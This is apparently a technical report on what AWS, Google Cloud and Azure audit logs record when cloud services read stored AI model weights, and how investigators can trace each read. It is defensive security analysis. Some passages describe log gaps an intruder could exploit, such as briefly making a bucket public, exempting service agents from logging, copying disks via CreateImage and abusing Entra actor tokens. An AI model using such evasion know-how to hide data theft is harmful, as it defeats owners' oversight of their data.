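userIdentity.accountId:  111122223333
userIdentity.invokedBy:  athena.amazonaws.com
```

This record can contain the answers to all four questions. There is an entry, and it identifies Athena and the account and role whose permissions Athena used. The arn ends with the session name, and an administrator can require users to put their own names there. The entry for the read then also identifies the initiator, so nobody has to match it with another entry.

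It is less certain that forward access sessions also preserve source identity. AWS says these sessions pass on the caller's "session attributes", which seem to include source identity. But AWS's exception for services that act on behalf of federated or workforce users does not exclude forward access sessions. Until AWS clarifies this, it is safer to require a recognisable session name as well.

The record can also be hard to distinguish from one left by a service role, because both have the type AssumedRole, a role name and an invokedBy field. To find out whether a person or the service assumed the role, the investigator has to check the role's trust policy or find the AssumeRole entry. This is harder when both employees and services can assume the same role, which is a good reason not to create one like that.

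The invokedBy field names only one service, even when several are involved, but the policy condition key aws:CalledVia lists the services in the chain. Another key, aws:ViaAWSService, is true for any forwarded request. An owner can use these keys to let a role read weights only directly, or only through an approved service. The keys apply only to forward access sessions, so they would not stop the Bedrock import or the CloudFront attack.

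### The newer inScopeOf field

The biggest gap in the CloudFront record is the distribution for which the service was acting. CloudTrail now has a field that could fill it. On 29 October 2024, AWS added inScopeOf to userIdentity and raised the version number of the log format to 1.11. The field can contain the following:

- sourceArn, the resource that led one service to make a request to another;
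- sourceAccount, the account that owns that resource;
- credentialsIssuedTo, the resource to which AWS issued the credentials; and
- issuerType, the type of that resource, such as a Lambda function.

The first two, sourceArn and sourceAccount, resemble the source conditions an owner can put in a bucket policy. If the log entries for CloudFront's reads included these fields, the owner could see a stranger's distribution and account number. The owner would still not know who the stranger was, but AWS could look up the account.

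AWS names Lambda, which runs short programs on request, and the Elastic Container Service, which runs packaged software, as examples of services to which the field applies, but doesn't give a full list. The record that Classmethod published in July 2026 shows the field in use for EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines. The field identifies the machine that held the credentials but contains no sourceArn or sourceAccount. The record also has no invokedBy field, because software on the customer's machine made the request, not an AWS service. Identifying the machine would be useful for an owner who serves a model from its own machines. However, this record is for a request to AWS's credentials service, and a record of an S3 read might look different.

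There is no good evidence on whether the inScopeOf field appears when a service principal reads an S3 object. AWS's sample log entries for S3 come from 2019, five years before the field existed, and they all show requests by named users. AWS has also published a record from September 2025 in which one of its storage services acts under its own name. That record uses event version 1.11 and has no inScopeOf field, but it reports routine maintenance rather than a request from one service to another, so there may have been no source resource to include.

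An owner can test what CloudTrail records for any service it uses. For CloudFront, the owner could point a test distribution at a test bucket with data events switched on, fetch a file and look at the CloudTrail entry. The owner should repeat the test for each service that can read the weights, because the field is optional and one service's behaviour is weak evidence about another's.

AWS introduced another possible source of this information in May 2025. Customers can add an eventContext field to their logs. This field includes the condition keys AWS evaluated when deciding whether to allow a request. In principle, these could include aws:SourceArn and aws:SourceAccount. However, eventContext is available only in event data stores, not in ordinary trails. Event data stores belong to CloudTrail Lake, which AWS closed to new customers on 31 May 2026. Existing customers can keep using it,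 but an owner who hadn't signed up by then can't get the field.

### S3 server access logs

S3 has a separate log, called server access logging, which the bucket's owner also has to switch on. It writes a line for each request to the bucket, with the object's name and the requester's identity. AWS delivers these logs on a best-effort basis, so some lines can arrive late or not at all. The logs therefore work better as a second source than as the only one.

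They can nevertheless contain an identity that CloudTrail lacks. In *Discrepancy Between CloudTrail and S3 Access Logs for GetObject Events*, a thread on AWS's question-and-answer forum, a customer describes sharing a bucket with a user in another account. The user downloaded a file in October 2024. Both logs recorded it, but differently:

| | CloudTrail | S3 server access log |
|---|---|---|
| Type of caller | AWSAccount | No separate field |
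| Account number | 555555555555 | 555555555555, within the user's identifier |
| User | Blank | user/external |

According to a reply posted under AWS's name, this is deliberate. CloudTrail protects the privacy of identities in other accounts, and no setting will make it show the user's identifier to the bucket's owner. An older reply suggests that putting the accounts in one AWS organisation would solve the problem, but AWS's reply contradicts it.

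This matters for service roles because a Bedrock import can run in one account and read weights from a bucket in another. If CloudTrail records the import role as it did the user in the thread, the bucket's owner will see only the other account's number there. The server access log may be the only record in the owner's account that names the role. The thread is about an ordinary user running a script, so it doesn't show whether the invokedBy field would still show Bedrock.

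AWS suggests matching lines from the two logs by time, object name and network address. This would be messy for the example model, because a program may send 100 requests for the same object within seconds. Both logs also include the ID that S3 gives each request, which should allow an exact match.

The owner of the other account may have a fuller entry. When CloudTrail sends records of the same action to two accounts, it gives both records the same sharedEventID. In AWS's example, Bob uses an encryption key that belongs to Alice, and each of them receives an entry. A business partner could look up the matching entry and tell the data's owner who ran the import, but a thief who controlled the other account would not.

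AWS's reply also suggests avoiding the problem by requiring outsiders to assume a role in the bucket owner's account before they read anything. CloudTrail then shows the owner the full role session. This requires changing how outsiders get access, and it helps with services only if they can use a role in that account.

### Work inside AWS

Finally, a service can act internally, without assuming a role or using the caller's permissions. Security Risk Advisors found an example in ec2:CreateImage, the request that makes a reusable image of a virtual machine. EC2 turns off the machine, copies its disks as snapshots, makes the image and turns the machine back on. CloudTrail records the CreateImage request, but in their test it did not record the snapshot.

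The permission checks have the same gap. A user normally needs permission for ec2:CreateSnapshot to take a snapshot, but someone with permission only for ec2:CreateImage can still get one by creating an image, because AWS checks only the request the user made. Even a company-wide rule against creating snapshots does not prevent this. AWS told the firm that this was expected behaviour and not a security issue.

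An abridged record would contain little more than this:

```
eventName:          CreateImage
userIdentity.type:  IAMUser
userIdentity.arn:   user/Diego
instanceId:         i-0123456789
```

Machines that serve a model often keep its weights on disk, so a snapshot of that disk would include them, even though taking it isn't a read from object storage. CloudTrail has no entry for the copying and nothing that names EC2 as the service that did it. It does name Diego as the initiator, because he had to send the CreateImage request himself. An investigator who knows how CreateImage works can infer that EC2 copied the disk. An alarm set only for CreateSnapshot would not go off.

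An intruder would still have to get the snapshot out of the owner's account. Security Risk Advisors describes an intruder making it public with a second request, ec2:ModifySnapshotAttribute, which needs its own permission. Reading the snapshot block by block through AWS's interface produces data events, which the owner again has to switch on. Someone with access to a public snapshot could also create a disk from it in their own account and read the weights there, without using that interface.

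The firm looked for similar cases in a sample of AWS services and found a few, though it says the behaviour is not widespread. For example, starting a virtual machine can create network connections, and setting up a default private network creates its subnets. None of the cases involves reading objects from S3. The findings date from July 2024, and there seems to be no published retest of CreateImage since. An owner who keeps weights on virtual machines should check the current behaviour by creating an image in a test account and searching CloudTrail for a CreateSnapshot entry.

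CloudTrail records some of AWS's internal work as service events, which are actions a service takes without a direct request from a customer. AWS gives the example of the Key Management Service automatically replacing the secret material behind a key. The record identifies the key and the account that owns it, but gives the caller only as "AWS Internal".

S3 Tables, a version of S3 for tabular data, provides a more informative record. The service periodically combines small files into larger ones so that queries run faster, which it can't do without reading them. This is the maintenance record from September 2025 mentioned above, abridged from a sample that AWS published:

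```
eventName:               TablesMaintenanceEvent
eventType:               AwsServiceEvent
userIdentity.type:       AWSService
userIdentity.invokedBy:  maintenance.s3tables.amazonaws.com
resources:               one table and its table bucket
activityType:            icebergCompaction
managementEvent:         true
```

The record lists the maintenance service, the table, the account that owns it and the type of work. Because it is a management event, the owner receives it without having to switch on data events. It covers a whole maintenance job, so an investigator can't use it to count reads or find out which files the service opened. The record also doesn't show what initiated the job. AWS generally defines the serviceEventDetails field as identifying what triggered an event, but in this sample the field contains only the type of work.

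S3 Tables isn't meant for model weights, so the record is not evidence that AWS logs internal reads of ordinary S3 objects in the same way. But it shows that AWS can give customers a log entry for work that nobody in their account requested. AWS chose not to log separately the copying that follows a customer's CreateImage request.

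## How do Google's service agents reach customer data, and what do Cloud Audit Logs record?

A Google Cloud service usually reads a customer's files through one of Google's service agents, whose address normally includes the customer's project number. A log entry with that address therefore shows both the service and the project it was working for, though finding out who started the work is harder. An entry for a CloudFront read on AWS may show only the service.

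### How an agent gets its access

Customers create most of the service accounts in their projects. Google automatically creates a few default accounts, such as the one that virtual machines can use, but leaves customers to manage them. It keeps service agents in a project that it owns, according to *Who Touched My GCP Project*, a guide for investigators by the cloud-security company Mitiga. Customers can grant roles to a service agent, but they can't use the account directly.

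Suppose the owner of some weights starts using Vertex AI in a project with the number 123456789012. Roughly the following happens:

1. Someone switches on Vertex AI in the project and uses it.
2. Google creates an agent outside the project, with the address service-123456789012@gcp-sa-aiplatform.iam.gserviceaccount.com.
3. Another Google account, service-agent-manager@system.gserviceaccount.com, gives the agent a role on the project.
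4. The project's audit log records the new role under the manager account's name.

The entry in step 4 may be the owner's only notice that a new identity can act in the project. Google Cloud's *Example logs for service accounts* shows that when an employee creates an ordinary service account, the log entry includes the employee's address. A service agent is created elsewhere, so the grant of its role is probably the first sign the owner can see. Owners can find such grants by searching for the manager account's address, but they have to know to search for it, because Google Cloud shows that account only in audit logs.

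The console hides service agents by default, probably to keep its permissions page readable and to stop administrators from removing roles that services need. Google also recommends that administrators exempt service agents from any rule that denies a permission to everybody. An owner who follows this advice when restricting access to the weights will block employees but leave the service agents' access unchanged.

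A customer can avoid the automatic role by asking Google to create the service agent before using the service. Google then creates the agent with no role, and the customer must grant one. The customer could grant a narrower role than usual, although Google warns that some services may not work properly without the usual role.

### How many agents there are

At BSides Las Vegas (2026), a security conference, the researcher Moshe Bernstein gave a talk called *Agents of Chaos* about finding flaws in Google Cloud through its service agents. He showed AgentMap, a browsable map of the agents and the services they depend on. It covered 153 services, 200 agents, 133 dependencies and 4,353 permissions, about 22 per agent.

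No single project is likely to have all 200, since Google creates most agents only when a customer uses the service. But the dependencies can leave a customer with more access paths than they expected. In AgentMap, for example, the role for Apigee, which manages companies' APIs, connects to logging, monitoring and access management, among others. AgentMap marks access management as a permission that an attacker might use to gain more privileges.

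The totals don't show how many agents can read objects in Cloud Storage. An owner of weights who wants that number has to work it out from the roles in their own project, and Vertex AI is the obvious place to start.

### Vertex AI has several agents

Google Cloud's *Service agents* lists at least nine agents for Vertex AI alone. Each has an address that begins with "service-" and the project number, followed by one of these names:

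| Name in the address | Role that Google grants on the project |
|---|---|
| gcp-sa-aiplatform | Vertex AI Service Agent |
| gcp-sa-aiplatform-ft | Vertex AI Service Agent |
| gcp-sa-aiplatform-pie | Vertex AI Service Agent |
| gcp-sa-aiplatform-cc | Vertex AI Custom Code Service Agent |
| gcp-sa-aiplatform-re | Vertex AI Reasoning Engine Service Agent |
| gcp-sa-vertex-eval | Vertex AI Rapid Eval Service Agent |
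| gcp-sa-aiplatform-is | None |
| gcp-sa-vertex-es | None |
| gcp-ri-aiplatform | None |

Google calls the agent at the top the primary agent, and a customer who asks for Vertex AI's agent receives that address. An alarm that watches only the primary agent would miss reads by the other eight. Google can add agents or change the form of their addresses at any time, so a rule that lists exact addresses will need updating.

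The automatic roles apply to the whole project, so an agent whose role includes permission to read objects can read them in every bucket, including buckets that nobody intended to use with Vertex AI. In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) found that the Custom Code agent can read and write Cloud Storage, and reported that Google called the default settings "working as intended". The abstract of a 2024 fwd:cloudsec conference talk, *Service Agents and the Search for Transitive Access in GCP*, had already raised the question of why Google so often gives agents administrator-level permissions.

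An owner can avoid much of this by keeping the weights in a project where nobody uses Vertex AI. The working project's agent then has no access until someone grants it a role on the weights' bucket, and that grant appears in the bucket's own policy.

The Google APIs Service Agent, whose address ends in cloudservices.gserviceaccount.com, may also be able to read customer data in older projects. It runs internal processes, mainly for virtual machines. Google Cloud gives it the broad Editor role in projects created before April 2026, and in newer ones if the customer turns on the Deployment Manager tool. Google recommends checking whether the role's permissions can safely be reduced.

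### What the entry for a read contains

With the right log switched on, a read by Vertex AI's primary agent would leave an entry roughly like this (the record is an illustration based on Google's field definitions):

```
log:                 data_access
serviceName:         storage.googleapis.com
methodName:          storage.objects.get
resourceName:        example-weights/model-001-of-100
authenticationInfo:
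  principalEmail:    service-123456789012@gcp-sa-aiplatform.iam.gserviceaccount.com
```

The important field is principalEmail, the address of the account that made the request. The part after the @ sign identifies the service that sent the request, Vertex AI, and the number before the @ sign identifies the project for which it was acting. The serviceName field is easily misread as the sender, but it gives the service that received the request, Cloud Storage.

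The project number in the agent's address is especially useful if the weights and the job are in different projects. Google writes the log entry to the project that holds the weights, and the number identifies the project that ran the job. If a stranger's project somehow had access, the entry would include that project's number too. The owner might not know whose project it was, but Google could look it up.

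If an agent belongs to a single resource, such as one database, its address contains a further identifier that lets an investigator narrow the search to that resource. The Vertex AI agents in the table belong to whole projects, so if several jobs in a project use the same agent, the log entries for its actions all have the same principalEmail, regardless of the job.

### When a service borrows an ordinary account

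When a job runs as a service account that the customer chose, principalEmail contains that account's address, such as weights-reader@example-project.iam.gserviceaccount.com. The service's own agent appears in another field, serviceAccountDelegationInfo, which lists identities that obtained temporary credentials for the account. Mitiga published a log entry in which this field lists the agent of Compute Engine, Google's virtual-machine service.

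An abridged record might look like this:

```
principalEmail:                  weights-reader@example-project...
serviceAccountDelegationInfo:    service-123456789012@compute-system...
```

A search for the agent in principalEmail alone would miss this read. The investigator should search both fields.

The same field, serviceAccountDelegationInfo, can identify a person. If Diego obtains credentials for weights-reader and downloads the files himself, the field should list him as the one who impersonated the account. But if he starts a job and a service impersonates the account to run it, the field will normally list the service's agent instead of Diego, because he hasn't exchanged any credentials himself. AWS's source identity has the same weakness when Bedrock assumes a role.

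As with AWS roles, a separate account for each team or model partly makes up for this, because a name such as weights-reader-speech-team in principalEmail indicates the team.

### The delegation history

Google designed a field to record the missing name. *Class ServiceDelegationHistory*, from Google's documentation for a programming library, describes the field as a history of delegation across services, for cases where "service A uses its own account to do something for user B". The documentation contrasts this field with serviceAccountDelegationInfo, which covers only direct exchanges of credentials.

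According to Google Cloud, the field, serviceDelegationHistory, contains the principal who created the job, the agent that carried out the action, the service to which the agent belongs, and the job ID. Google's example comes from BigQuery Connection, which links BigQuery to data outside it. Shortened, it looks like this:

```
principalEmail:          bqcx-442188550395-jujw@gcp-sa-bigquery-condel...
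serviceDelegationHistory:
  originalPrincipal:     user:my-user@example.com
  serviceDomain:         bigquery.googleapis.com
```

If Vertex AI's agents added the same field when they read weights, each of the 10,000 entries for the example model would contain the engineer's name, and nobody would have to match the reads to a job by time. This would be a better record than the one CloudTrail keeps for a Bedrock import.

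Only some agents add this field. Google's only example is the BigQuery Connection agent, and there is no good evidence that any agent that reads model files adds it. An owner who depends on Vertex AI should check Google's current list of supporting agents, then test by starting a job on a dummy model with the log switched on and looking for the engineer's name in the entries.

Even where the field exists, it may not include the job ID. Google lists the ID among the contents, but its sample record has none, so an investigator may identify the person and still have to work out which of their jobs it was. The original principal is whoever created the job, so if an intruder edits Diego's year-old transfer job and sends the files to a different bucket, the field might still contain Diego's name. The investigator would look for the edit in the log of configuration changes.

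Software can also miss the serviceDelegationHistory field. Google Cloud's audit-log format reference lists six fields for authenticationInfo and omits this one. A security tool that keeps only the listed fields would discard the initiator's name, so an owner should check the tool's copy of the log as well as the original.

### Switching the right log on

Google divides the Data Access log for Cloud Storage into three parts, and the owner has to switch each of them on. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage* sorts the operations as follows:

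| Part of the log | Examples |
|---|---|
| ADMIN_READ | Looking at a bucket's settings or access policy |
| DATA_READ | Reading an object, listing objects, copying an object |
| DATA_WRITE | Creating, moving or deleting an object, copying an object |

An owner of model weights needs to enable DATA_READ audit logs. An owner who enables only DATA_WRITE, perhaps to catch tampering, gets no log entry when a service agent downloads the model.

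Copying appears twice in the table because Google logs the read and the write separately. The read entry has a destination field with the name of the bucket that received the copy. If an intruder uses a service to copy the weights to their own bucket, the log in the owner's project should contain that bucket's name, even though the owner can't see inside it. When a service loads the files onto its own machines, there is no destination bucket to record.

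The log can become large. If each entry took 2 kilobytes, the 10,000 reads in one full load would produce 20 megabytes of log, and a thousand loads a day would produce 20 gigabytes. Google suggests that customers who exceed their free allowance can exclude Data Access entries from storage. An owner who excludes them everywhere loses the record of access to the weights, so it would be better to keep the entries for the bucket that stores the weights.

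Administrators can also exempt particular identities from the log. For Cloud Storage, the setting would look roughly like this:

```
service:           storage.googleapis.com
logType:           DATA_READ
exemptedMembers:   service-123456789012@gcp-sa-aiplatform...
```

Google would then write no entry when that agent reads an object. Exempting the agent that loads the model all day would shrink the log the most, but it would leave the same gap in the record as an AWS filter that excludes a busy role.

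Adding an exemption or switching the log off changes the project's access policy, so either action leaves an entry in the Admin Activity log. An alarm on such changes is worth having, though it may be unreliable. According to Permiso Security, an identity-security company, the details showing that someone disabled logging for all services are in a field called serviceData, and exported copies of the log can lack those details. Google has marked the field for retirement, but added Cloud Storage to the list of services that use it at some point after 21 January 2026. An owner whose alarm runs on exported logs can test the alarm by switching logging off in a test project.

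### Reads without an entry, or without a name

Three of Google's stated exceptions remain even when DATA_READ is on. They matter to very different degrees.

Cloud Audit Logs do not record access to public objects. An intruder who can edit the bucket's access policy could make the weights public, download them from anywhere and make them private again, and the Data Access log would not record the download. The Admin Activity log would still record both policy changes and who made them. An owner who sees that a bucket was public for 20 minutes should assume that someone copied the contents.

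The logs also omit changes made by Object Lifecycle Management and Autoclass, two features that automatically delete old objects or move them to cheaper storage according to rules. Neither feature gives outsiders access to the files, so the gap matters mainly if the owner wants to know why a model has disappeared.

The remaining exception applies when a signed-in person downloads a file in a browser outside Google's console. Google logs the read but removes the person's email address and IP address from the entry. An employee with proper access could take the weights this way, one file at a time, and the log would show the downloads but not who made them. A service agent doesn't use a browser, so the entries for its reads should keep its email address.

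For these cases, Google points customers to Cloud Storage usage logs, a separate record that they must also set up. It makes sense to use these logs alongside the main log, as with S3 server access logs.

Owners can improve the entries for reads by their own software. A program can attach up to four labels to a Cloud Storage request, each with a value of up to 1,200 characters, and Google copies them into the log entry. A loading script could add its job number and the name of the engineer who launched it:

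```
x-goog-custom-audit-job:     load-model-0417
x-goog-custom-audit-user:    diego
```

Nobody verifies the label the script writes, so an intruder could label a theft as an ordinary load. Some owners hand out signed URLs, which are links that carry their own permission to read a file. These owners can at least include the label in the signature, which forces the recipient to send it with the request. Labels don't solve the problem for service agents, because Google's software composes their requests and the customer usually can't add a label.

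### Finding the job in the Vertex AI log

If the entry for the read has no initiator, the next place to look is the log of the service that made the read. Vertex AI's audit log is now called Agent Platform. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information* lists the requests the log covers, including creating or cancelling a training pipeline, creating a tuning job (which trains a finished model further) and creating a pool of machines for running models.

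These requests change the configuration, so Google records them in the Admin Activity log, which is always on. An engineer who creates a tuning job should appear there under their own address. Viewing an existing job is an ADMIN_READ operation, and logging for those operations is off by default. An intruder could therefore study the owner's past jobs to learn where the weights are without leaving a log entry, but would leave one by creating a job.

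Neither the Agent Platform log nor the Cloud Storage log is enough alone, so the investigator has to match the two, as with a Bedrock import, but here by project number, type of agent and time. The match is weak if several people created jobs shortly before the reads, or if a job waited in a queue for hours before it started. A deployed model may also load its weights again whenever Google adds or replaces a machine, perhaps months after anyone requested anything.

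Separate projects or service accounts make the match easier, but they don't help with reads that have already happened.

### The four questions and the example model

Suppose Diego starts a Vertex AI job that reads the whole terabyte in 10,000 requests. What the owner can learn depends on the settings and on the identity that reads the files:

| Situation | Entries for the reads | Service | Customer's project | Initiator |
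|---|---|---|---|---|
| DATA_READ is off | None | No | No | Perhaps, from the entry for the job |
| Vertex AI's agent reads the files | 10,000 | Yes, in the agent's address | Yes, in the agent's address | Only by matching the reads to a job |
| The agent also adds serviceDelegationHistory | 10,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes, as the job's creator |
| The job runs as the owner's service account | 10,000 | Probably, in serviceAccountDelegationInfo | Yes, in the account's address | Only by matching, though the account's name may show the team |
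| An exemption covers the agent | None | No | No | Perhaps, from the entry for the job |

The second row is the case to plan for, because little is known about which agents add the history. Its record is still much better than CloudTrail's basic record of a read by a service principal, because every entry includes the project number.

That number helps against some thieves, but not against an intruder who uses Diego's stolen credentials in the owner's own project. The investigator then needs other evidence that it wasn't Diego, such as an unfamiliar network address in the entry for the job.

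The number reveals an outsider directing the service from another project only when the service uses a separate agent for each project. In Apigee, Google's analytics system used internal accounts, and Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Apigee Cross-Tenant Data Exfiltration via Confused Deputy* describes how an attacker could make them read other customers' Cloud Storage objects. A log entry with such an account's address would identify Google to the owner, but not the attacker's project.

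Someone inside Google who misused a Vertex AI service agent directly might leave 10,000 normal-looking reads with no matching job. An owner who routinely matched reads to jobs could notice this, if the reads went through Cloud Storage in the usual way. With dozens of automatic reloads a day, however, the owner could easily attribute a few reads without an obvious job to a machine restarting. Google records some access by its own staff in a separate log, Access Transparency.

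## How do Microsoft's services reach customer data, and what do Azure logs record?

An Azure service usually reads a customer's blobs (objects in Blob Storage) through either a managed identity, which belongs to one of the customer's own resources, such as a machine-learning workspace, or a first-party application, which belongs to Microsoft. If the customer has switched on the right log, the entry for a read can identify either one, but finding the person who started the work usually takes a second log.

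### Who controls the permissions

When the owner of the example model creates a workspace in Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's service for training and running models, Azure gives the workspace a managed identity in the owner's directory. Azure also manages the secret that the identity uses to authenticate, so no employee holds a key that could be lost. The identity can't read the weights until the owner grants it access. Microsoft's *Configure resource instance rules and trusted services* describes a company that gives a project in Azure AI Foundry, a platform for building AI applications, a role that lets it read, write and delete blobs. A project that only loads a model needs only read permission.

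An owner who checks only roles can miss identities that can read the weights. In storage accounts with a "hierarchical namespace", which gives them real directories, a customer can grant the managed identity access without a role, according to Microsoft, by adding it to the access control list of a single directory or blob.

Microsoft controls the credentials of its first-party applications and largely decides what they may do in its other services. A customer can still grant such an application a role on a storage account. Customers can also disable applications in their directory, but Microsoft strongly advises against doing this on the basis of sign-in data, because it could lock out the whole organisation.

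Entra's audit log now makes it easier to find out why an application is in a customer's directory. According to *Understand Why a Service Principal Was Created in Your Entra Tenant* (2026), by the Microsoft employee milgo, the log includes extra details when it records a new service principal. For Microsoft's own applications, these include the subscriptions that made the application eligible to appear. The log also gives the home directory of the application's owner, which the customer can use to check that an application with a Microsoft-sounding name really belongs to Microsoft.

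### The firewall's exception for trusted services

A storage account's firewall filters requests by source. According to Microsoft, it blocks requests from other Azure services unless the customer allows them. Its rules apply only to the account's public endpoints, so they don't affect requests that arrive through a private endpoint, an address inside the customer's own network.

Some Azure services connect from networks that the customer can't list in a firewall rule, so the trusted-service exception lets them through. The customer decides whether to turn the exception on, but Microsoft chooses which services it covers. Microsoft treats these services in two ways.

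Twelve services can perform only the operations Microsoft has listed for them. Azure Data Explorer, for example, can read data to load into its own tables, and Azure Import/Export can export data from storage. The service must be registered in a subscription in the same Entra directory as the storage account, so a stranger's Data Explorer in another directory doesn't qualify. This makes an attack like the one through CloudFront harder.

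For a much longer list of services, including Azure Machine Learning, Azure AI Search and Data Factory (which copies data between stores), the exception only opens the firewall. These services also need permission through a managed identity.

Azure Backup appears on both lists. Its fixed operations cover a type of virtual-machine disk, while its backup vaults use managed identities. A backup of the containers that hold the weights would therefore probably use the vault's identity. The exception allows all Azure Backup operations without requiring the customer to name a vault, so Microsoft recommends the narrower resource instance rules.

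### What the read log contains

Azure records reads of blobs in a log category called StorageRead, which the customer has to switch on. Google Cloud's *Collect Microsoft Azure Resource logs*, a guide to importing these logs into Google's security software, points out that this takes a separate diagnostic setting for each resource. An owner who keeps copies of the weights in three storage accounts therefore needs three diagnostic settings.

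Microsoft's *Azure Blob Storage monitoring data reference* defines the fields. These are the most useful ones for tracing a read:

| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| identity type | How the caller proved its identity, such as OAuth (a token from Entra), an account key, a signed link or nothing at all |
| requester appId | The application that made the request |
| requester objectId and tenantId | The caller's entry in Entra and the directory it belongs to |
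| requester upn | The user's sign-in name |
| delegatedResource | An Azure resource that reads on behalf of the storage owner |
| callerIpAddress | The caller's network address and port |
| tokenHash | A fingerprint of the token or key |
| objectKey | The path to the blob |
| downloadRange | The part of the blob that the caller requested |
| responseBodySize | The number of bytes that Azure sent |

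If the workspace reads the first 100 megabytes of the example model, the entry would look roughly like this (the record is an illustration based on Microsoft's field definitions):

```
category:              StorageRead
operationName:         GetBlob
identity.type:         OAuth
requester.appId:       [application ID of the managed identity]
requester.objectId:    [the workspace's managed identity]
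requester.tenantId:    [the owner's directory]
principals.type:       ServicePrincipal
callerIpAddress:       [address and port]
objectKey:             /exampleweights/models/model-001-of-100
downloadRange:         bytes=0-99999999
```

Both identifiers for the caller are long strings of letters and digits, so an investigator has to look them up in Entra to find the workspace. This is harder after somebody has deleted the workspace, so it is useful to keep a list of which resource each identifier belongs to. Azure also lets a customer attach one managed identity to several resources, in which case the objectId narrows the search to those resources but not to a single one.

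An investigator can add up the ranges in the log's 10,000 entries to tell whether the caller downloaded the whole terabyte or stopped halfway. Entries with the same tokenHash fingerprint come from the same token, but two jobs in one workspace could share a token, so the fingerprint doesn't reliably separate them.

Azure's logs don't mark reads by trusted services, and none of the fields Microsoft lists records which firewall rule let a request through. If the service uses a managed identity, the entry should look like the illustration above. For the twelve services with fixed operations, Microsoft lists their purposes but not the identities they use, so an owner doesn't know in advance what to search for. Their entries most likely show the application ID of a Microsoft application.

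The delegatedResource field could make such an entry much more informative, because it holds the full identifier of the resource that reads on the owner's behalf. Microsoft's example is a virtual machine. The field is similar to the sourceArn that CloudTrail can now record. Microsoft doesn't say which services fill in delegatedResource, so the owner should test each one with a dummy file. A separate table counts storage operations instead of listing them, and one of its columns holds the name of a system service in the data centre. That name might identify a trusted service, but a count can't be traced to a particular read.

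### Reads that show a person, and reads that show nobody

The best case for the audit trail is a service that reads the weights with a token issued for a user. Microsoft's sample record for this log contains both an application ID and a person's address. So if Diego used a Microsoft application that read the weights with his token, the entry could identify both Diego and the application, much as a forward access session does on AWS.

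The worst case for tracing is an account key, a password that gives access to the whole storage account. The log records the key's name, "key1" or "key2", and its fingerprint. If an employee, a service and a thief all used key1, their log entries would differ only in details such as network address and software. Azure lets customers disable account keys, and an owner who wants to trace reads of the weights should do so.

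Azure logs record anonymous reads under their own identity type. Unlike on Google Cloud, an owner whose weights were briefly public should be able to find downloads by strangers and their network addresses.

If StorageRead was off, the owner still has some evidence, because Azure collects metrics automatically, according to Microsoft's *Monitor Azure Blob Storage*. The Egress metric measures the data that leaves the storage account each minute, including data that stays within Azure. The customer can break it down by operation and type of authentication. Reading the whole example model in an hour would add about 17 gigabytes a minute, which would stand out in a normally unused account but could easily be hard to distinguish from ordinary loads in one that serves the model all day. The metric doesn't identify the caller.

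### Sign-in logs for Microsoft's applications

A caller that uses OAuth must get a token from Entra before it can read a blob, and Entra records this as a sign-in. Entra logs sign-ins by managed identities in a separate category, ManagedIdentitySignInLogs, so an investigator who searches only the general service principal log won't find the workspace's sign-ins.

Microsoft now also exports sign-ins by its own applications, in a log category called MicrosoftServicePrincipalSignInLogs. The log records token requests when Microsoft's services authenticate to each other within a customer's directory. Microsoft gives the example of Teams contacting Word when a user opens a document. Customers have to switch the log on, and Microsoft still described it as a preview in November 2025.

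Microsoft says the log is complex, produces a lot of data and isn't essential for security investigations. That is probably right for most companies. An owner of valuable weights has more reason to keep the log, because it could show that a Microsoft application had obtained a token for Azure Storage when nobody had asked the application to do anything.

The log can identify the service but not the initiator. According to Microsoft, the columns include the application, the target resource, the credential used and a token identifier, but not a user or the caller's network address. The credential can show when an application uses a key for the first time. An attacker might have added that key, or Microsoft might have routinely replaced the old one, and the customer can't tell which.

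Matching a sign-in to the reads is also awkward. One token can cover all 10,000 requests, so the sign-in log may have a single entry for the whole download. The storage log contains a fingerprint of the token but has no field for the token identifier that appears in the sign-in log, so the investigator has to match the two logs by application and time.

Even identifying an application from its ID can be difficult. Microsoft publishes a partial list, which includes Azure Machine Learning. The version of the list for Azure in China gives the same ID to the authentication service Azure ESTS and the data-processing service HDInsight, and another pair of unrelated applications also share an ID. The IDs are supposed to be unique, so at least two entries must be wrong. The ownership details in the customer's directory are more reliable.

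### The four questions and the example model

Suppose Diego starts a job that reads the whole terabyte from Blob Storage. The results would be as follows:

| How the job reads the weights | Entries for the reads | Service | Customer's resource | Initiator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any method, with StorageRead off | None, though the Egress metric rises | No | Only the storage account that sent the data | No |
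| Managed identity of one workspace | 10,000 | Yes, after a lookup in Entra | Yes, after the same lookup | Only by matching the reads to a job |
| First-party application | 10,000, if its reads go through the usual interface | Yes, from the application ID | Perhaps, in delegatedResource | Only by matching |
| A service with Diego's own token | 10,000 | Yes, from the application ID | Perhaps, in delegatedResource | Yes |
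| Account key | 10,000 | No | No | No |

For stored model weights, the managed identity is the case to plan for. It compares well with a Google service agent because an identity belonging to a single workspace has a narrower scope than one shared across a whole project. The workspace's records are needed to identify the person who submitted the job.

A reader from another organisation would be easy to notice if it used an identity from its own directory, because the requester's tenantId would be unfamiliar.

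### Actor tokens

A log entry can also name a person who did not take the recorded action. *One Token to rule them all* (2025), by the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema, described a flaw that could have produced such entries in almost any organisation that used Entra. The flaw involved actor tokens, undocumented credentials that let one Microsoft service act as a user when it contacts another. Exchange, Microsoft's email service, used them to act for users in SharePoint and in the directory.

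An actor token let its holder act as any user of the service it was issued for. It lasted 24 hours, and nobody could revoke it. Conditional Access didn't apply to it, so customers had no setting that would have protected them.

These powers were meant to apply only within one organisation's directory. But Azure AD Graph, an old interface for managing directories, did not properly check which directory a token came from. With a token from his own test directory, Mollema could act as any user in another directory, including a Global Administrator, who has the highest level of control. He tried this only on directories he was allowed to test, but he thought it would have worked on every directory in the world, except probably those in Microsoft's separate national clouds.

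MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241*, the public record of the flaw, classifies it as improper authentication that let an attacker gain privileges. Practical 365 reports that the flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.0.

Customers would have seen very little of an attack:

| What happened | What the customer's logs recorded |
|---|---|
| A service obtained an actor token | Nothing |
| The holder used it to act as a user | Nothing at that point |
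| The holder read the directory through Azure AD Graph | Nothing |
| The holder changed the directory | Usually an audit entry |

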